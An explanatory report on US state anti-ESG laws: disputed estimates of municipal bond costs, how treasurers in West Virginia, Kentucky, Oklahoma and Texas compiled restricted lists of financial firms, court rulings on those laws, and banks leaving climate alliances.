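In March 2024, the consulting firm TXP put the damage much higher in a study commissioned by the research foundation of the Texas Association of Business, a business lobby. InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says* reported the figure that became best known, a cost to the state of more than $700 million.

TXP measured the underwriting spread, the part of the proceeds that the underwriter keeps as payment, rather than interest rates. For local governments in Texas, the average spread appeared to rise from $5.61 per $1,000 borrowed in fiscal year 2021 to $10.94 in 2022 and $13.12 in 2023. TXP calculated an excess cost of $270.4 million, then used a model of the Texas economy to estimate how much spending and employment would disappear if governments had that much less for other purposes.

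The modeled losses were $668.7 million in economic activity and $37.1 million in tax revenue, according to the Texas Association of Business' *TABCCF Releases Study Highlighting Economic Impact of Tightening Texas’ Municipal Bond Market*. Adding the two, for a total of just over $700 million, counts some money twice because taxes come out of economic activity. Value added, which avoids counting the same goods at each stage of production, fell by only $342.6 million in the model.

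The spread data should have raised suspicion, because spreads on the state government's own bonds hardly changed even though the five departed banks had historically handled more than 60 percent of its underwriting. Marlowe doubted that the effect was as large as TXP claimed and pointed out that the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022. Martin Luby, who teaches public affairs at the University of Texas, also found the increase surprisingly large. Comptroller Glenn Hegar called TXP's work "a study that was commissioned with an answer already in mind".

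*Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working as Intended*, by Isaac and Ginn for the American Energy Institute, which promotes fossil fuels, pointed out the mistake: the state's Bond Review Board had weighted its averages differently in 2022 and 2023 than in earlier years. The board corrected the figures in May 2024, two months after TXP's study came out. The correction lowered the average spread for 2022 and 2023 from $12.03 to $6.38 per $1,000, compared with $6.03 from 2015 to 2021.

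Jason Isaac, the institute's founder, was hardly neutral, since he had promoted the energy law while at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, and the paper names no funder. But the state's own reports support him on this point. The Texas Bond Review Board originally put the total cost of issuing local debt in 2021, including lawyers' and advisers' fees as well as the spread, at $15.20 per $1,000. A year later it put the 2021 cost at $42.38, a difference that only a change of method could explain.

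The figures published so far show no sign that issuing costs doubled. The Texas Bond Review Board recorded a total of $17.50 in 2019, before the laws. Its *2023 Local Government Annual Report* (2024) gives $16.87 for 2022 and $16.52 for 2023, and its *2025 Local Government Annual Report* (2026) gives $17.58 for 2024 and $15.75 for 2025.

Those averages could still hide a small increase, because the typical bond issue grew from $27 million in 2021 to almost $39 million in 2023, and larger issues tend to cost less per $1,000. Even so, the corrected spread was only 35 cents per $1,000 higher than before the laws. On the $47 billion that local governments borrowed in 2023, that is about $16 million, some of which may have been unrelated to the laws.

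The business association added a note saying that TXP had used the original data. It maintained that a less competitive market costs taxpayers money, as other studies had found. TXP's dollar figures are no longer evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

Isaac and Ginn's argument against Garrett and Ivanov was less convincing. They argued that weaker competition would probably raise fees first, and fees had not risen. But bidders in an auction compete on yield, so a bank with fewer rivals can bid a higher yield, which costs the city more, without raising its fees. Statewide averages also combine the governments that lost their usual banks with the many that never used those banks.

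In a letter to members of Congress, Hegar objected more broadly that too many things affect borrowing costs to blame any change on the laws. This is a good argument against TXP's year-over-year comparison but a weaker one against Garrett and Ivanov, because a rise in national interest rates would also have affected the borrowers they used for comparison.

### Oklahoma's 59 basis points

Oklahoma passed a similar law in 2022. A study by the University of Central Oklahoma's economics department, released by the Oklahoma Rural Association in April 2024, found that the law had raised municipalities' borrowing costs by an average of 59 basis points. Bond Case Briefs does not mention who paid for the study.

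The American Energy Institute accused the researchers of choosing data and comparisons that suited their conclusion. Paul Tice of the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, added that the average yield on an index of Oklahoma municipal bonds had fallen by 14 basis points since October 2022 and had moved in step with bonds elsewhere. Tice's figures do not settle the matter, because the index tracks bonds that investors already trade, whereas losing an underwriter affects the price a city gets when it sells new ones.

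The size of the estimate is a better reason for doubt. An average of 59 basis points is about four times the average that Garrett and Ivanov found in Texas, and well above even their highest figure for the most reliant borrowers. Losing several large banks might affect a smaller market more, but an effect that large needs stronger evidence than the Texas result does.

The consultancy Econsult Solutions produced a much lower figure for Oklahoma, estimating in 2023 that a law like Texas's would cost the state $49 million in extra interest on a year's bonds. The Sunrise Project, a climate nonprofit, commissioned the work. Econsult applied the Texas findings to other states, so its figure cannot independently confirm them.

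## How state treasurers' restricted lists work

In July 2022, West Virginia became the first state to publish a list of financial firms it accused of boycotting fossil fuels, about a month before Texas published its own. Riley Moore, the state treasurer, had proposed the law behind the list. The law took effect on June 10, according to slides from the West Virginia State Treasurer's Office (2022).

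West Virginia's law is narrower than Texas's. A listed firm can lose only the state's own banking business. Pension funds don't have to sell shares under the law, and cities can still choose their own underwriters.

### West Virginia's statute

*West Virginia Code §12-1C* defines a boycott, much as the Texas law does, as action meant to penalize a company or limit business with it because the company works in fossil fuels or deals with another that does.

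A financial firm's conduct does not count as a boycott if it has a "reasonable business purpose". The statute defines this as any purpose directly related to the firm's financial success or stability, risks, legal obligations or liability. The exception is broad, but the treasurer decides whether a bank's explanation fits it.

The treasurer may rely on a firm's certification that it is not boycotting energy companies, on public statements by the firm or its senior people, and on information from government bodies. Complaints from energy companies and news reports are not enough on their own. The treasurer also can't force a firm to hand over legally protected information, such as confidential business records, so the office may learn little about a bank's lending beyond what the bank chooses to reveal.

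The procedure has five steps:

1. The treasurer sends the firm a written notice 45 days before listing it.
2. The firm has 30 days from receiving the notice to show that it is not boycotting energy companies.
3. If it fails, the treasurer posts its name online and sends the list to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers. The list must state that inclusion does not mean a firm is unsafe.
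4. The treasurer may then disqualify the firm from bidding for state banking contracts or refuse to sign one with it. The treasurer may also make any bank that wins a contract promise not to boycott energy companies.
5. A firm that shows it has ceased all boycott activity comes off the list.

The law permits, but does not require, the treasurer to turn listed firms away. It also exempts the West Virginia Investment Management Board, which invests the state's pension money.

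### The warnings of 2022 and 2024

For the first list, Moore's staff read the published environmental and social policies of firms the office had already approved to hold state deposits or provide sweep accounts, which move idle cash into short-term investments. The office sent notices to six firms, and all six replied. The office put five of them on the list: BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo.

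The sixth, U.S. Bancorp, stayed off the list by showing that it had dropped its policies against financing coal mining, coal power and pipeline construction, according to the office's announcement, *Anti-Fossil Fuel Policies Make Restricted Institutions Ineligible for State Banking Contracts*. Moore said the other five had written policies "categorically limiting" their dealings with companies in certain coal businesses, instead of considering each company's finances and risks.

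In February 2024 Moore warned six more banks: BMO, Citibank, Fifth Third, HSBC, Northern Trust and TD Bank. That April he listed all but BMO and Fifth Third, which had both told him they were not shunning fossil fuels, as Tate reported in *Warned By Treasurer, 2 Banks Avoided List Of Restricted Institutions*. Moore told The Dominion Post that BMO had removed "an offending policy" from its website after getting his letter and had shown that it had revoked others. Fifth Third had worked with his office to clarify its policies.

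Moore said that the firms on his first list had changed nothing and that he would be glad to remove any that did, according to the News and Sentinel's *W.Va. Treasurer announces four more banks on restricted list* (2024). Across both rounds, he had warned 12 firms and left three off the list. He explained all three decisions by what the banks had withdrawn or clarified, and cited no new loans to coal companies.

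### Written policies and actual lending

The firms Moore warned in 2022 denied boycotting anyone. Morgan Stanley told him that it had more than a dozen fossil fuel clients with a meaningful presence in West Virginia, according to The Hill. It also cited a recent report by the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, that named the bank one of the "Dirty Dozen" top financiers of fossil fuels. Morgan Stanley's chief legal officer argued that nobody who considered that report could conclude that the bank was boycotting energy companies.

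Goldman Sachs made the same defense, according to *In West Virginia, banks cite Green criticism as red state credential* (Kerber, 2022). It cited the report, which the Sierra Club had helped produce, as showing that it had provided $119 billion in fossil fuel financing since 2016. The Sierra Club agreed that the banks were not boycotting the industry, and its campaign manager called the idea "just the latest flavor of climate denial".

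Morgan Stanley's reply didn't fully answer Moore, who objected to rules about particular kinds of coal business, because a bank can lend billions to oil companies and still refuse every new coal mine. Other figures are harder to reconcile with a boycott of coal. Tate reported in 2024, using Sierra Club data, that six of the nine firms then on the list were among the top banks financing coal-burning utilities. A seventh, BlackRock, was financing EQT, the state's largest producer of natural gas.

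The statute makes this kind of mismatch likely because published policies are easier to find than declined loan applications. A bank that lends heavily to coal utilities but has a restrictive policy on its website is easier to list than one that has quietly stopped lending to them. The first bank can also avoid the list by deleting the policy, without changing its lending.

When Moore's successor, Larry Pack, added Santander Bank to the list in November 2025, he said that financial institutions had abandoned the language of ESG since Donald Trump's election, but that "actions speak louder than words" and many continued the same practices. Yet he too had relied on the firms' policies and other public statements, according to the West Virginia State Treasurer's Office's *Treasurer Pack Adds Santander Bank to Restricted Financial Institutions List* (2025). The office counted nine barred banks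 after adding Santander, the same number as in April 2024, so at least one earlier firm must have come off the list.

A law that makes banks withdraw their coal policies can help the coal industry even if it produces no new lending. Campaigners value a bank's announcement of such a policy partly for its political effect, so withdrawing the policy can weaken their campaign.

### Kentucky's 11 firms

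In January 2023 Kentucky's treasurer, Allison Ball, published a list of 11 firms. Seven were European, including BNP Paribas and HSBC. The others were BlackRock, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Climate First Bank. Kentucky's law goes further than West Virginia's because, like the Texas law, it can force state bodies to sell their shares in a firm on the list that does not stop its boycott. The law makes exceptions, such as when a sale would lose money, according to American Banker.

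Kentucky's test, like the Texas one, mentions environmental pledges. It covers action against a company that works in fossil fuels "and does not commit or pledge" to exceed legal environmental standards, as quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *Kentucky Treasurer Targets 11 Firms for 'Energy Company Boycotts'*. A bank that lends only to oil companies with such pledges would therefore risk being listed.

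JPMorgan said that its practices complied with Kentucky law and that it hoped "a deeper look at these facts would lead to reconsideration", according to Banking Dive. The bank is no longer on the Kentucky State Treasurer's *Restricted Financial Institutions List* (2026), which Ball's successor, Mark Metcalf, issued that January. The other ten firms are still on the list, which gives no reason for the change.

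Kentucky's County Employees Retirement System, one of the pension systems that was supposed to act on Ball's list, refused. In February 2023 its board chair, Betty Pendergrass, wrote to Ball that the requirements were "inconsistent with its fiduciary responsibilities" and that the law itself therefore exempted the system, according to Ropes & Gray. Philip Morris had once cited the same duty to stop pension funds from divesting, but here a pension fund cited it to refuse a law meant to punish divestment.

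### Oklahoma's shrinking list

Oklahoma's treasurer, Todd Russ, began by sending out a questionnaire about ESG policies and received almost 160 replies. In 2023 he listed 13 firms that he considered hostile to oil and gas companies or that had not answered the questionnaire, according to the Southwest Ledger's *Treasurer singles out 13 institutions as violators of state's new ESG law*. The law targets institutions that "inflict economic harm" on fossil fuel companies, as quoted in HPPR's *Oklahoma ban on state business with 'woke' banks could topple* (2024).

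By August 2023 only six firms remained on the list: BlackRock, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan, Bank of America, State Street and Climate First Bank. The other seven had come off without giving up a boycott. They had told Russ's office that the law did not apply to them because they were not publicly traded, a spokesperson explained in the Southwest Ledger's *BlackRock still on state's list of banned institutions*. One of them, WCM Investment Management, also said it had never received the questionnaire.

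Pension fund leaders warned that Oklahoma's list could affect millions of dollars in state investments, and local governments said it had left financing for their projects in "limbo", according to KGOU's *Oklahoma treasurer whittles down financial institution blacklist*. In July 2024 a judge permanently blocked enforcement of the law.

The idea behind the list has outlasted it. In 2026 the board that invests Oklahoma's tobacco settlement money adopted a policy of weighing "Oklahoma values" and ESG factors when it hires money managers. One board member challenged the policy, and a former attorney general said it could create legal risks. The board hired a new manager before the current attorney general had given an opinion (Monies, 2026, *TSET investment policy on Oklahoma values draws legal questions*).

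### How Texas chose firms and removed them

The Texas comptroller's office first looked for firms that had made public climate pledges, starting with the roughly 700 investment firms in Climate Action 100+, whose members press large polluters to cut emissions. It narrowed these to firms that had also joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance or the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. The office also used ESG data from the research company MSCI to find what Comptroller Glenn Hegar called "suspects". A critic told E&E News, in *Inside Texas' attempt to turn ESG upside down*, that officials could "manipulate the weights" and change the rules.

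Hegar maintained that the process was transparent and gave firms "a definitive path to removal". But he acknowledged in *Comptroller Glenn Hegar's Statement Following Today's Update to List of Financial Companies* (Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, 2025) that his office had started without "an existing set of criteria".

A firm's removal from a list does not always mean that it has changed its behavior. In November 2023 the Texas Comptroller removed Credit Suisse only because it had merged into UBS, which was already listed. The Comptroller also added five firms that month. The number of listed investment funds fell from about 350 then to about 332 in June 2025.

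BlackRock was the only company on all four states' first lists. The lists differed partly because officials searched in different places. West Virginia checked the firms that handled its cash, Texas looked for members of climate groups, and Oklahoma relied on its questionnaire.

| State | Official in charge | Legal test | Firms listed | Main exemptions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
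| West Virginia | Treasurer Larry Pack | Acting against fossil fuel companies without a "reasonable business purpose" | 5 in July 2022, 9 in November 2025 | The state's investment board | In force |
| Kentucky | Treasurer Mark Metcalf | Acting against fossil fuel companies that have not pledged to exceed environmental law | 11 in January 2023, 10 in January 2026 | Sales that would lose money; conflict with fiduciary duty | In force |
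| Oklahoma | Treasurer Todd Russ | Acting to "inflict economic harm" on fossil fuel companies | 13 at first, 6 in August 2023 | Firms that are not publicly traded | Blocked by a court since July 2024 |
| Texas | Comptroller Don Huffines, whom Sarah Eckhardt defeated in November 2026 | Acting against fossil fuel companies without an "ordinary business purpose" | 10 in August 2022, more than a dozen by February 2026 | Sales that would lose money; conflict with fiduciary duty; funds run by outside managers | Enforceable during an appeal |

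A federal court blocked the Texas law in February 2026, but an appeals court suspended that order in May, according to Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG "Boycott Law"* (2026).

### The officials' case

Officials argue that state money should not reward firms that are trying to shut down the state's main industries. In West Virginia, coal, oil and gas companies paid nearly $769 million in severance taxes (charged on extracted resources) in the fiscal year before the first list, or 13 percent of the state's general revenue. Moore said that a firm with policies meant to weaken those industries had "a clear conflict of interest in handling taxpayer dollars". In Kentucky, Ball accused the listed companies of cutting off "the lifeblood of capital" to the state's signature industries.

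A private customer could change banks for such a reason, and a state that depends on coal has more cause than most. "Conflict of interest" is a stretch, though, because a bank that processes the state's payments does not gain by processing them badly. The harm to the industry also depends on how many loans the banks have refused, which the lists do not measure. Matt Frey, a spokesperson for Ball, told S&P Global that the energy sector provided nearly 8 percent of Kentucky's jobs, but he knew of no financial analysis of the possible effects of moving away from the large US banks on the list.

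Russ argued instead that boycotting a major industry such as oil and gas makes a fund less diversified, which raises its risk and may lower its returns. The same reasoning applies to a state that refuses to invest with some of the country's largest financial firms.

### Why a list appeals to an elected treasurer

State treasurers rarely make national news, and publishing a list is an easy way to do it. The office has to read some policies, write some letters and publish a page of names. Moore's office presented the law to North Dakota legislators two days before publishing its first list. Moore was running for Congress when he announced the 2024 additions, as Blaze Media noted in *West Virginia won't do business with 4 major financial institutions*. The Wall Street Journal featured Russ in 2025 for his part in changing banks' ESG practices, according to OK Energy Today's *Treasurer featured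 in Wall Street Journal over shift of political activism* (2025).

The costs are harder to see and mostly fall on others. If West Virginia bars the bank that would have offered the best terms on an account, the state gets worse terms, but nobody learns what the barred bank would have offered. Where the laws raise borrowing costs, cities and school districts pay the extra interest. A treasurer can also claim credit for taking a firm off the list. Hegar called BlackRock's removal "a meaningful victory".

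None of this shows that the officials were insincere, since a treasurer can believe in a policy that also helps in the next election. The lists have also outlasted the treasurers who started them in West Virginia and Kentucky. Texas may be different, because in November 2026 voters there elected Sarah Eckhardt, the first Democratic comptroller in decades (Serrano, 2026, *Sarah Eckhardt defeats Don Huffines to become Texas comptroller*). As long as the law stands, Eckhardt will have to keep a list, but will have considerable discretion over which firms it includes.

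## How courts have ruled on anti-ESG laws

Since 2024, judges have blocked anti-ESG measures in Missouri, Oklahoma and Texas, on different grounds in each state. In May 2026 an appeals court let Texas enforce its energy-boycott law again while the state appeals.

### Speech, spending and clear rules

The first issue is whether refusing to do business with someone is a form of speech. The First Amendment protects conduct only if it conveys a message without explanation, as burning a flag does. Some law schools had restricted military recruiters' access to students because the military excluded openly gay people. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that this was not protected expression, because someone who saw a recruiter interviewing off campus would not know why. A bank's refusal to lend to an oil driller is similar, since an onlooker can't see the reason for it. However, the First Amendment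 does protect urging other people to join a boycott and marching in support of one.

States also argue that they are only choosing how to spend their own money. The Liberty Justice Center, a legal group supporting Texas, told the appeals court in its 2026 brief that there has never been a First Amendment right to government subsidies. But while a private investor can drop a bank for almost any reason, a state must obey the Constitution when it spends. It generally can't cancel a road builder's contract because the owner criticized the governor. A state therefore has more freedom to drop a firm for what it does than for what it says.

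The remaining issue is whether the laws are clear enough. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it lacks standards to keep officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech.

### The ruling against the Texas law

The American Sustainable Business Council sued Texas in August 2024. The council belongs to a network whose members include Patagonia and Ben & Jerry's, according to ESG Dive. The comptroller had listed funds run by two of the council's members, Etho Capital and Sphere. Both firms keep fossil fuel companies out of their funds. Etho also joined a climate strike in 2019, and Sphere took part in a "Virtual March to Retire Big Oil" in 2024.

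In *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the council in an opinion filed on February 4, 2026. He found the law overbroad, meaning that it punished a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it could legitimately forbid, because of a catch-all in its definition of a boycott. Besides refusing to deal with energy companies and ending business with them, the definition covers "any action that is intended to penalize" them, harm them economically or "limit commercial relations" with them. Albright thought the plain meaning of those words included warning about the risks of fossil fuels and joining groups that oppose them.

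Albright also found the law vague. "Penalize" could mean costing an oil company money or just attending the climate strike. To "limit commercial relations" could mean ending current business, declining new business or doing somewhat less business. The law exempts actions with an "ordinary business purpose", but the comptroller had listed firms that said they had such a purpose, without explaining why he did not believe them. The comptroller had also said publicly that firms could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing. Albright treated this as evidence of arbitrary enforcement.

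The vagueness finding is less convincing for these plaintiffs. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the Texas Attorney General's Office pointed out that the chief executives of Etho and Sphere had both sworn that their funds excluded fossil fuel companies. People whose conduct a law plainly covers usually can't challenge it for being vague to someone else. The two firms could guess why they were on the list, even if they didn't know how much they would have to change to get off it.

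Albright barred the comptroller and the attorney general from enforcing either the investment rules or the contract pledge. By then, state funds had sold holdings worth billions of dollars, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The council had not yet sought a ruling on its separate claim against the clauses that bar lawsuits over the law and make challengers pay the state's legal costs. Texas responded to that claim by noting that the council had been able to sue.

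### The Arkansas precedent

The strongest precedent for states defending anti-ESG laws is a 2022 decision by the full Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas and six other states. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper, had challenged a state law that required public contractors to pledge not to boycott Israel. The court upheld the law, reading it to prohibit only economic decisions, which left the newspaper free to criticize Israel or the pledge itself. The court reasoned that commercial decisions are not inherently expressive because they are "invisible to observers unless explained". It also held that a contractor who signs such a pledge is disclosing a fact about its business, not professing a belief. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

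Texas asked Albright to read its own law the same way. When a list of specific acts ends in a general phrase, judges often limit the phrase to acts of the same kind. On that reading, "any action" would cover charging an oil company higher fees or setting standards it could not meet, but not marching against it. If Albright rejected that reading, Texas asked him to strike out the general phrase and leave the bans on "refusing to deal" and "terminating business activities" in force.

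Albright instead gave the words their plain meaning. He relied partly on two earlier rulings by federal trial judges against Texas's Israel-boycott law, which contains the same catch-all. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, had set both rulings aside on jurisdictional grounds without deciding the free-speech question. In one of the rulings, the judge had agreed with the state that merely refusing to do business is not inherently expressive.

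The Texas and Arkansas decisions therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Albright's overbreadth ruling rests on the catch-all, and he did not hold that a bank has a constitutional right to turn down drillers. He also did not discuss the Arkansas decision or explain why he could not remove the catch-all and keep the rest of the law. Those omissions give Texas its most promising arguments on appeal.

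### The appeal

In April 2026 Albright refused to suspend his order. The Climate Litigation Database summarizes his reasons in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*, its record of the case under a later comptroller's name. He thought Texas was unlikely to win by arguing that it was acting only as a market participant. He also found that firms were losing the chance to compete for state investments because of their speech, and that the state's predictions of harm to its contracts were speculative.

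On May 29, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel put Albright's order on hold in a single sentence that gave no reasons. Two of the judges were Democratic appointees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026).

In the Fifth Circuit's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), Judge James Ho added an opinion that neither of his colleagues joined. Ho wrote that the Texas law "is about spending, not speech" and that officials may "boycott those who boycott others". He argued that if Texas could not attach this condition to its money, the federal laws that deny funds to institutions that discriminate by race or sex would also be at risk. The comparison supports a ban on refusing to deal. It gives weaker support to the law's catch-all clause, because a college can argue against those federal laws without losing its funding,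 whereas Judge Albright read the Texas law as penalizing advocacy.

The other two judges may have been thinking about standing, which requires plaintiffs to show that the officials they sue caused their injury. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit threw out a contractor's challenge to the Israel pledge because Houston, not the attorney general, was enforcing it. Texas says the energy pledge is materially identical, so the appeals court could leave that pledge in place without deciding whether it violates free speech. The council's case against the list is stronger on standing because the comptroller compiles the list himself.

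On June 3 the attorney general's office indicated that it would resume enforcement, according to Latham & Watkins. Texas had filed its opening brief on May 4, and the council's brief was due on July 2, according to *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* in the Climate Litigation Database. In *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice*, Wilson (2026) expected the court to rule on the law itself in early to mid-2027.

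In its 2025 filing, Texas listed 11 other states with similar laws. None of them is in the Fifth Circuit, so judges in those states could follow that court's decision or ignore it. Federal judges in two of the 11, Arkansas and North Dakota, already have to follow the Eighth Circuit.

### Rules for brokers and proxy advisers

Missouri tried to regulate financial advice instead of its own spending. Its rules required brokers and advisers to get a client's written consent before taking ESG objectives into account. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, sued in August 2023, and a federal court permanently blocked the rules a year later. Missouri did not appeal.

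According to Wilson's summary of the ruling, Missouri's rules violated the First Amendment, were too vague, and were preempted by federal securities and pension laws. Preemption was the hardest problem to fix, since clearer wording would not have helped. Missouri also could not argue that it was just choosing its own business partners, because the money belonged to private clients. The finance industry used preemption to override a state, as tobacco companies had used it to override cities.

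In 2025 Texas passed a law on proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. It required disclosures and disclaimers on recommendations involving ESG. The two main firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, sued in July. In August a federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the law, finding that it probably compelled speech or discriminated by viewpoint. The case was still pending in April 2026. The speech question is simpler here than in the energy boycott case because a voting recommendation is plainly speech.

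### The Oklahoma pensioner

Don Keenan, who challenged Oklahoma's law in 2023, had no objection to oil and gas operations, according to the Southwest Ledger's *Oklahoma County judge rules state's anti-ESG Act unconstitutional*. He had spent 19.5 years in the military, then worked for the state's employment agency, and was later the human resources director of an oil refinery in Tulsa. He argued that the law used his pension fund for a purpose the state constitution did not allow.

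Oklahoma's constitution says a public retirement system's assets must be held in trust for the "exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and running the system. The board of the Oklahoma Public Employees Retirement System had estimated that leaving the firms on the state's list would cost $9.7 million in commissions, taxes and fees, and it used exceptions in the law to keep two of them. Todd Russ, the state treasurer, wrote to the board that this went against the law's "letter and spirit" and told it to start the process again. He argued that several funds would cost almost nothing to move, and that savings over six years could offset the $575,000 cost of moving another.

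A trial judge blocked the law in 2024 for violating five provisions of the state constitution, including those on free speech and due process. In April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court, in *Keenan v. Russ*, upheld the injunction based on the pension clause alone. The treasurer had said that the law served two purposes, one of which was to stop financial firms from discriminating against energy companies. The court held that this gave the pension board a "dual purpose" when the constitution allowed only one. Russ pointed out that the law excused a fund from any requirement that conflicted with its fiduciary duty, but by the court's reasoning, the second purpose violated the constitution whether or not the fund lost money.

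The court voted 5 to 3, but only one dissenter defended the law, according to NonDoc's *Energy Discrimination Elimination Act*. Chief Justice Dustin Rowe argued that legislators can rule out certain financial firms because the constitution tells the state to invest pension money "as provided by law". The other two dissenters objected to the procedure, partly because Keenan had died in April 2025, during the appeal.

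The ruling is narrower than the trial judge's order. The court upheld the injunction to the extent that it protects the retirement system, and did not consider whether the law violates free speech or is too vague. It is therefore unclear whether the state can still apply the law to other public contracts, including those for city bonds.

### What kind of law could survive

A legislature could start with the wording Texas proposed as a fallback, which prohibits refusing to deal and ending business but omits "any action". Under that wording, joining a march would no longer count as a boycott, and the law would be close to the one the Eighth Circuit upheld.

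An anti-boycott law would still need a clear way to separate a boycott from an ordinary business decision. Texas does not define "ordinary business purpose", while West Virginia defines its equivalent term broadly. West Virginia's definition makes its law easier to obey, but it would excuse almost any bank that could point to a financial risk in lending to coal companies.

Officials would also need evidence of what a firm did. Texas told the court that belonging to a climate group was not enough to put a firm on its list, yet it removed BlackRock after the company left two such groups. Even under a narrower law, then, a listed firm might show that the state was punishing it for its associations. A record of rejected loans would be better evidence, but banks rarely publish one, so the law most likely to survive in court would be hard to enforce.

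Legislatures that rely on fiduciary rules don't have to define a boycott. The Oklahoma court said that statutes may reinforce the pension system's exclusive purpose, and gave the example of an existing statute that requires trustees to act "solely in the interest" of members. Such a rule bars trustees from selling oil shares to protect the climate and from dropping a bank to protect the oil industry.

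Plaintiffs can also challenge ESG practices under existing pension law. A pilot sued American Airlines under the federal pension law for failing to monitor how BlackRock voted the shares in the airline's retirement plan. The court found a breach of the duty of loyalty, Wilson reports, but in September 2025 it awarded no damages. It ordered the airline to tie the votes to financial considerations, which still permits votes for environmental proposals when the reasons are financial.

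OK Energy Today's *Supreme Court rules anti-ESG law is unconstitutional* (2026) reports that after the Oklahoma ruling, the treasurer's office said it had to make "sound business decisions as a fiduciary for the state" with or without a statute. A treasurer who picks the state's banks contract by contract does not need to publish a list, and a bank that loses a contract this way would have trouble proving why.

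## What banks and asset managers did under pressure

While the states defended their laws in court, many of the firms those laws targeted made public concessions. Between 2022 and 2025, the largest American banks and asset managers left the main climate alliances they had joined. It is harder to tell whether they also changed their lending, holdings and shareholder votes, and how much the state laws influenced their decisions.

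### Leaving the alliances

Three groups mattered most. Texas had begun its search for boycotters with Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to bring the emissions tied to their lending to net zero by 2050, so that no more greenhouse gas would enter the air than left it. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative asked investment firms for a similar promise.

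Vanguard, one of the "big three" American index fund managers alongside BlackRock and State Street, quit the asset managers' initiative in 2022. In early 2024 State Street left Climate Action 100+ and BlackRock largely stepped back from it, citing legal considerations, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026).

The banks held out longer. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations* reports that the alliance grew from 43 banks in 2021 to more than 140 in 2024. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, its main Wall Street competitors followed within weeks, and Canadian banks left in early 2025. In April the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. That slowed the departures only briefly. HSBC left in July, and UBS and Barclays in August. Barclays said that without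 most of the global banks, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that the alliance closed in October after a vote of its members.

BlackRock left the asset managers' initiative in January 2025, and the group suspended its work shortly afterward. That October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

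The state lists alone don't explain this timing. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo stayed in the alliance for more than two years after West Virginia listed them in July 2022. Then, in November 2024, Donald Trump won the presidential election, and 11 states sued the big three asset managers, citing their membership in similar groups as evidence of an illegal agreement. A listed bank risks losing one state's business, but a firm that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure of climate banking alliance* also attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits.

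Each exit then made the next more likely. Hartanto and colleagues examined the share prices of 102 listed banks around the time of the withdrawals. On average, the banks that left saw no measurable gain, though investors responded more favorably to exits by American banks. On several of the exit dates, shares in banks that remained members did worse than expected. Campaigners had hoped that banks would follow one another in shunning fossil fuels, but once the best-known members had left, other banks followed them out.

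### Coal, the Arctic and climate targets

Some banks also rewrote their policies. In December 2023 Bank of America replaced its bans on financing new coal mines, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling with a promise to review such deals more closely. The change removed the kind of categorical rule West Virginia's treasurer had objected to, but did not oblige the bank to make any new loans.

Wells Fargo went further and abandoned its 2050 goal and its interim 2030 targets. The other five major US banks still had theirs in early 2025, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Ben Cushing of the Sierra Club considered these internal commitments far more important than alliance membership, although the club had judged the targets too weak to meet global climate goals. In Singapore, where the state laws did not apply, the three large local banks kept their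 net-zero plans after the alliance closed.

### BlackRock's return to favor in Texas

Texas took BlackRock off its restricted list in June 2025, five months after the company left the asset managers' initiative. The state never had much financial power over BlackRock. The $8.5 billion that the Texas Permanent School Fund withdrew in March 2024 was less than 0.1 percent of the money the company managed.

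BlackRock had other reasons to want good relations with Texas. Bernd (2026) reports in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* that the company was investing heavily in the state's data centers and the gas plants that power them. In May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in the electrical trades, which the data center industry badly needs. BlackRock was also a leading sponsor of that year's Texas Tribune Festival, where an executive said that "in Texas, we've not always told our story". Bernd calls the campaign to win back the state's Republican leaders almost completely successful. The campaign did not end the state's antitrust lawsuit.

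### How shareholders might restrain trade

The lawsuit rests on a theory about common ownership, in which the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. Normally a coal producer that cuts output loses sales to its competitors. Suppose the cut costs it $10 million in profit, but the resulting rise in coal prices earns its competitors $15 million. The industry as a whole gains $5 million, so an investor who owns 10 percent of every coal company gains $500,000, while one who owns only the first company loses money. The investor with a stake in every company would have a reason to want all of them to mine less coal, and enough votes at each for management to listen.

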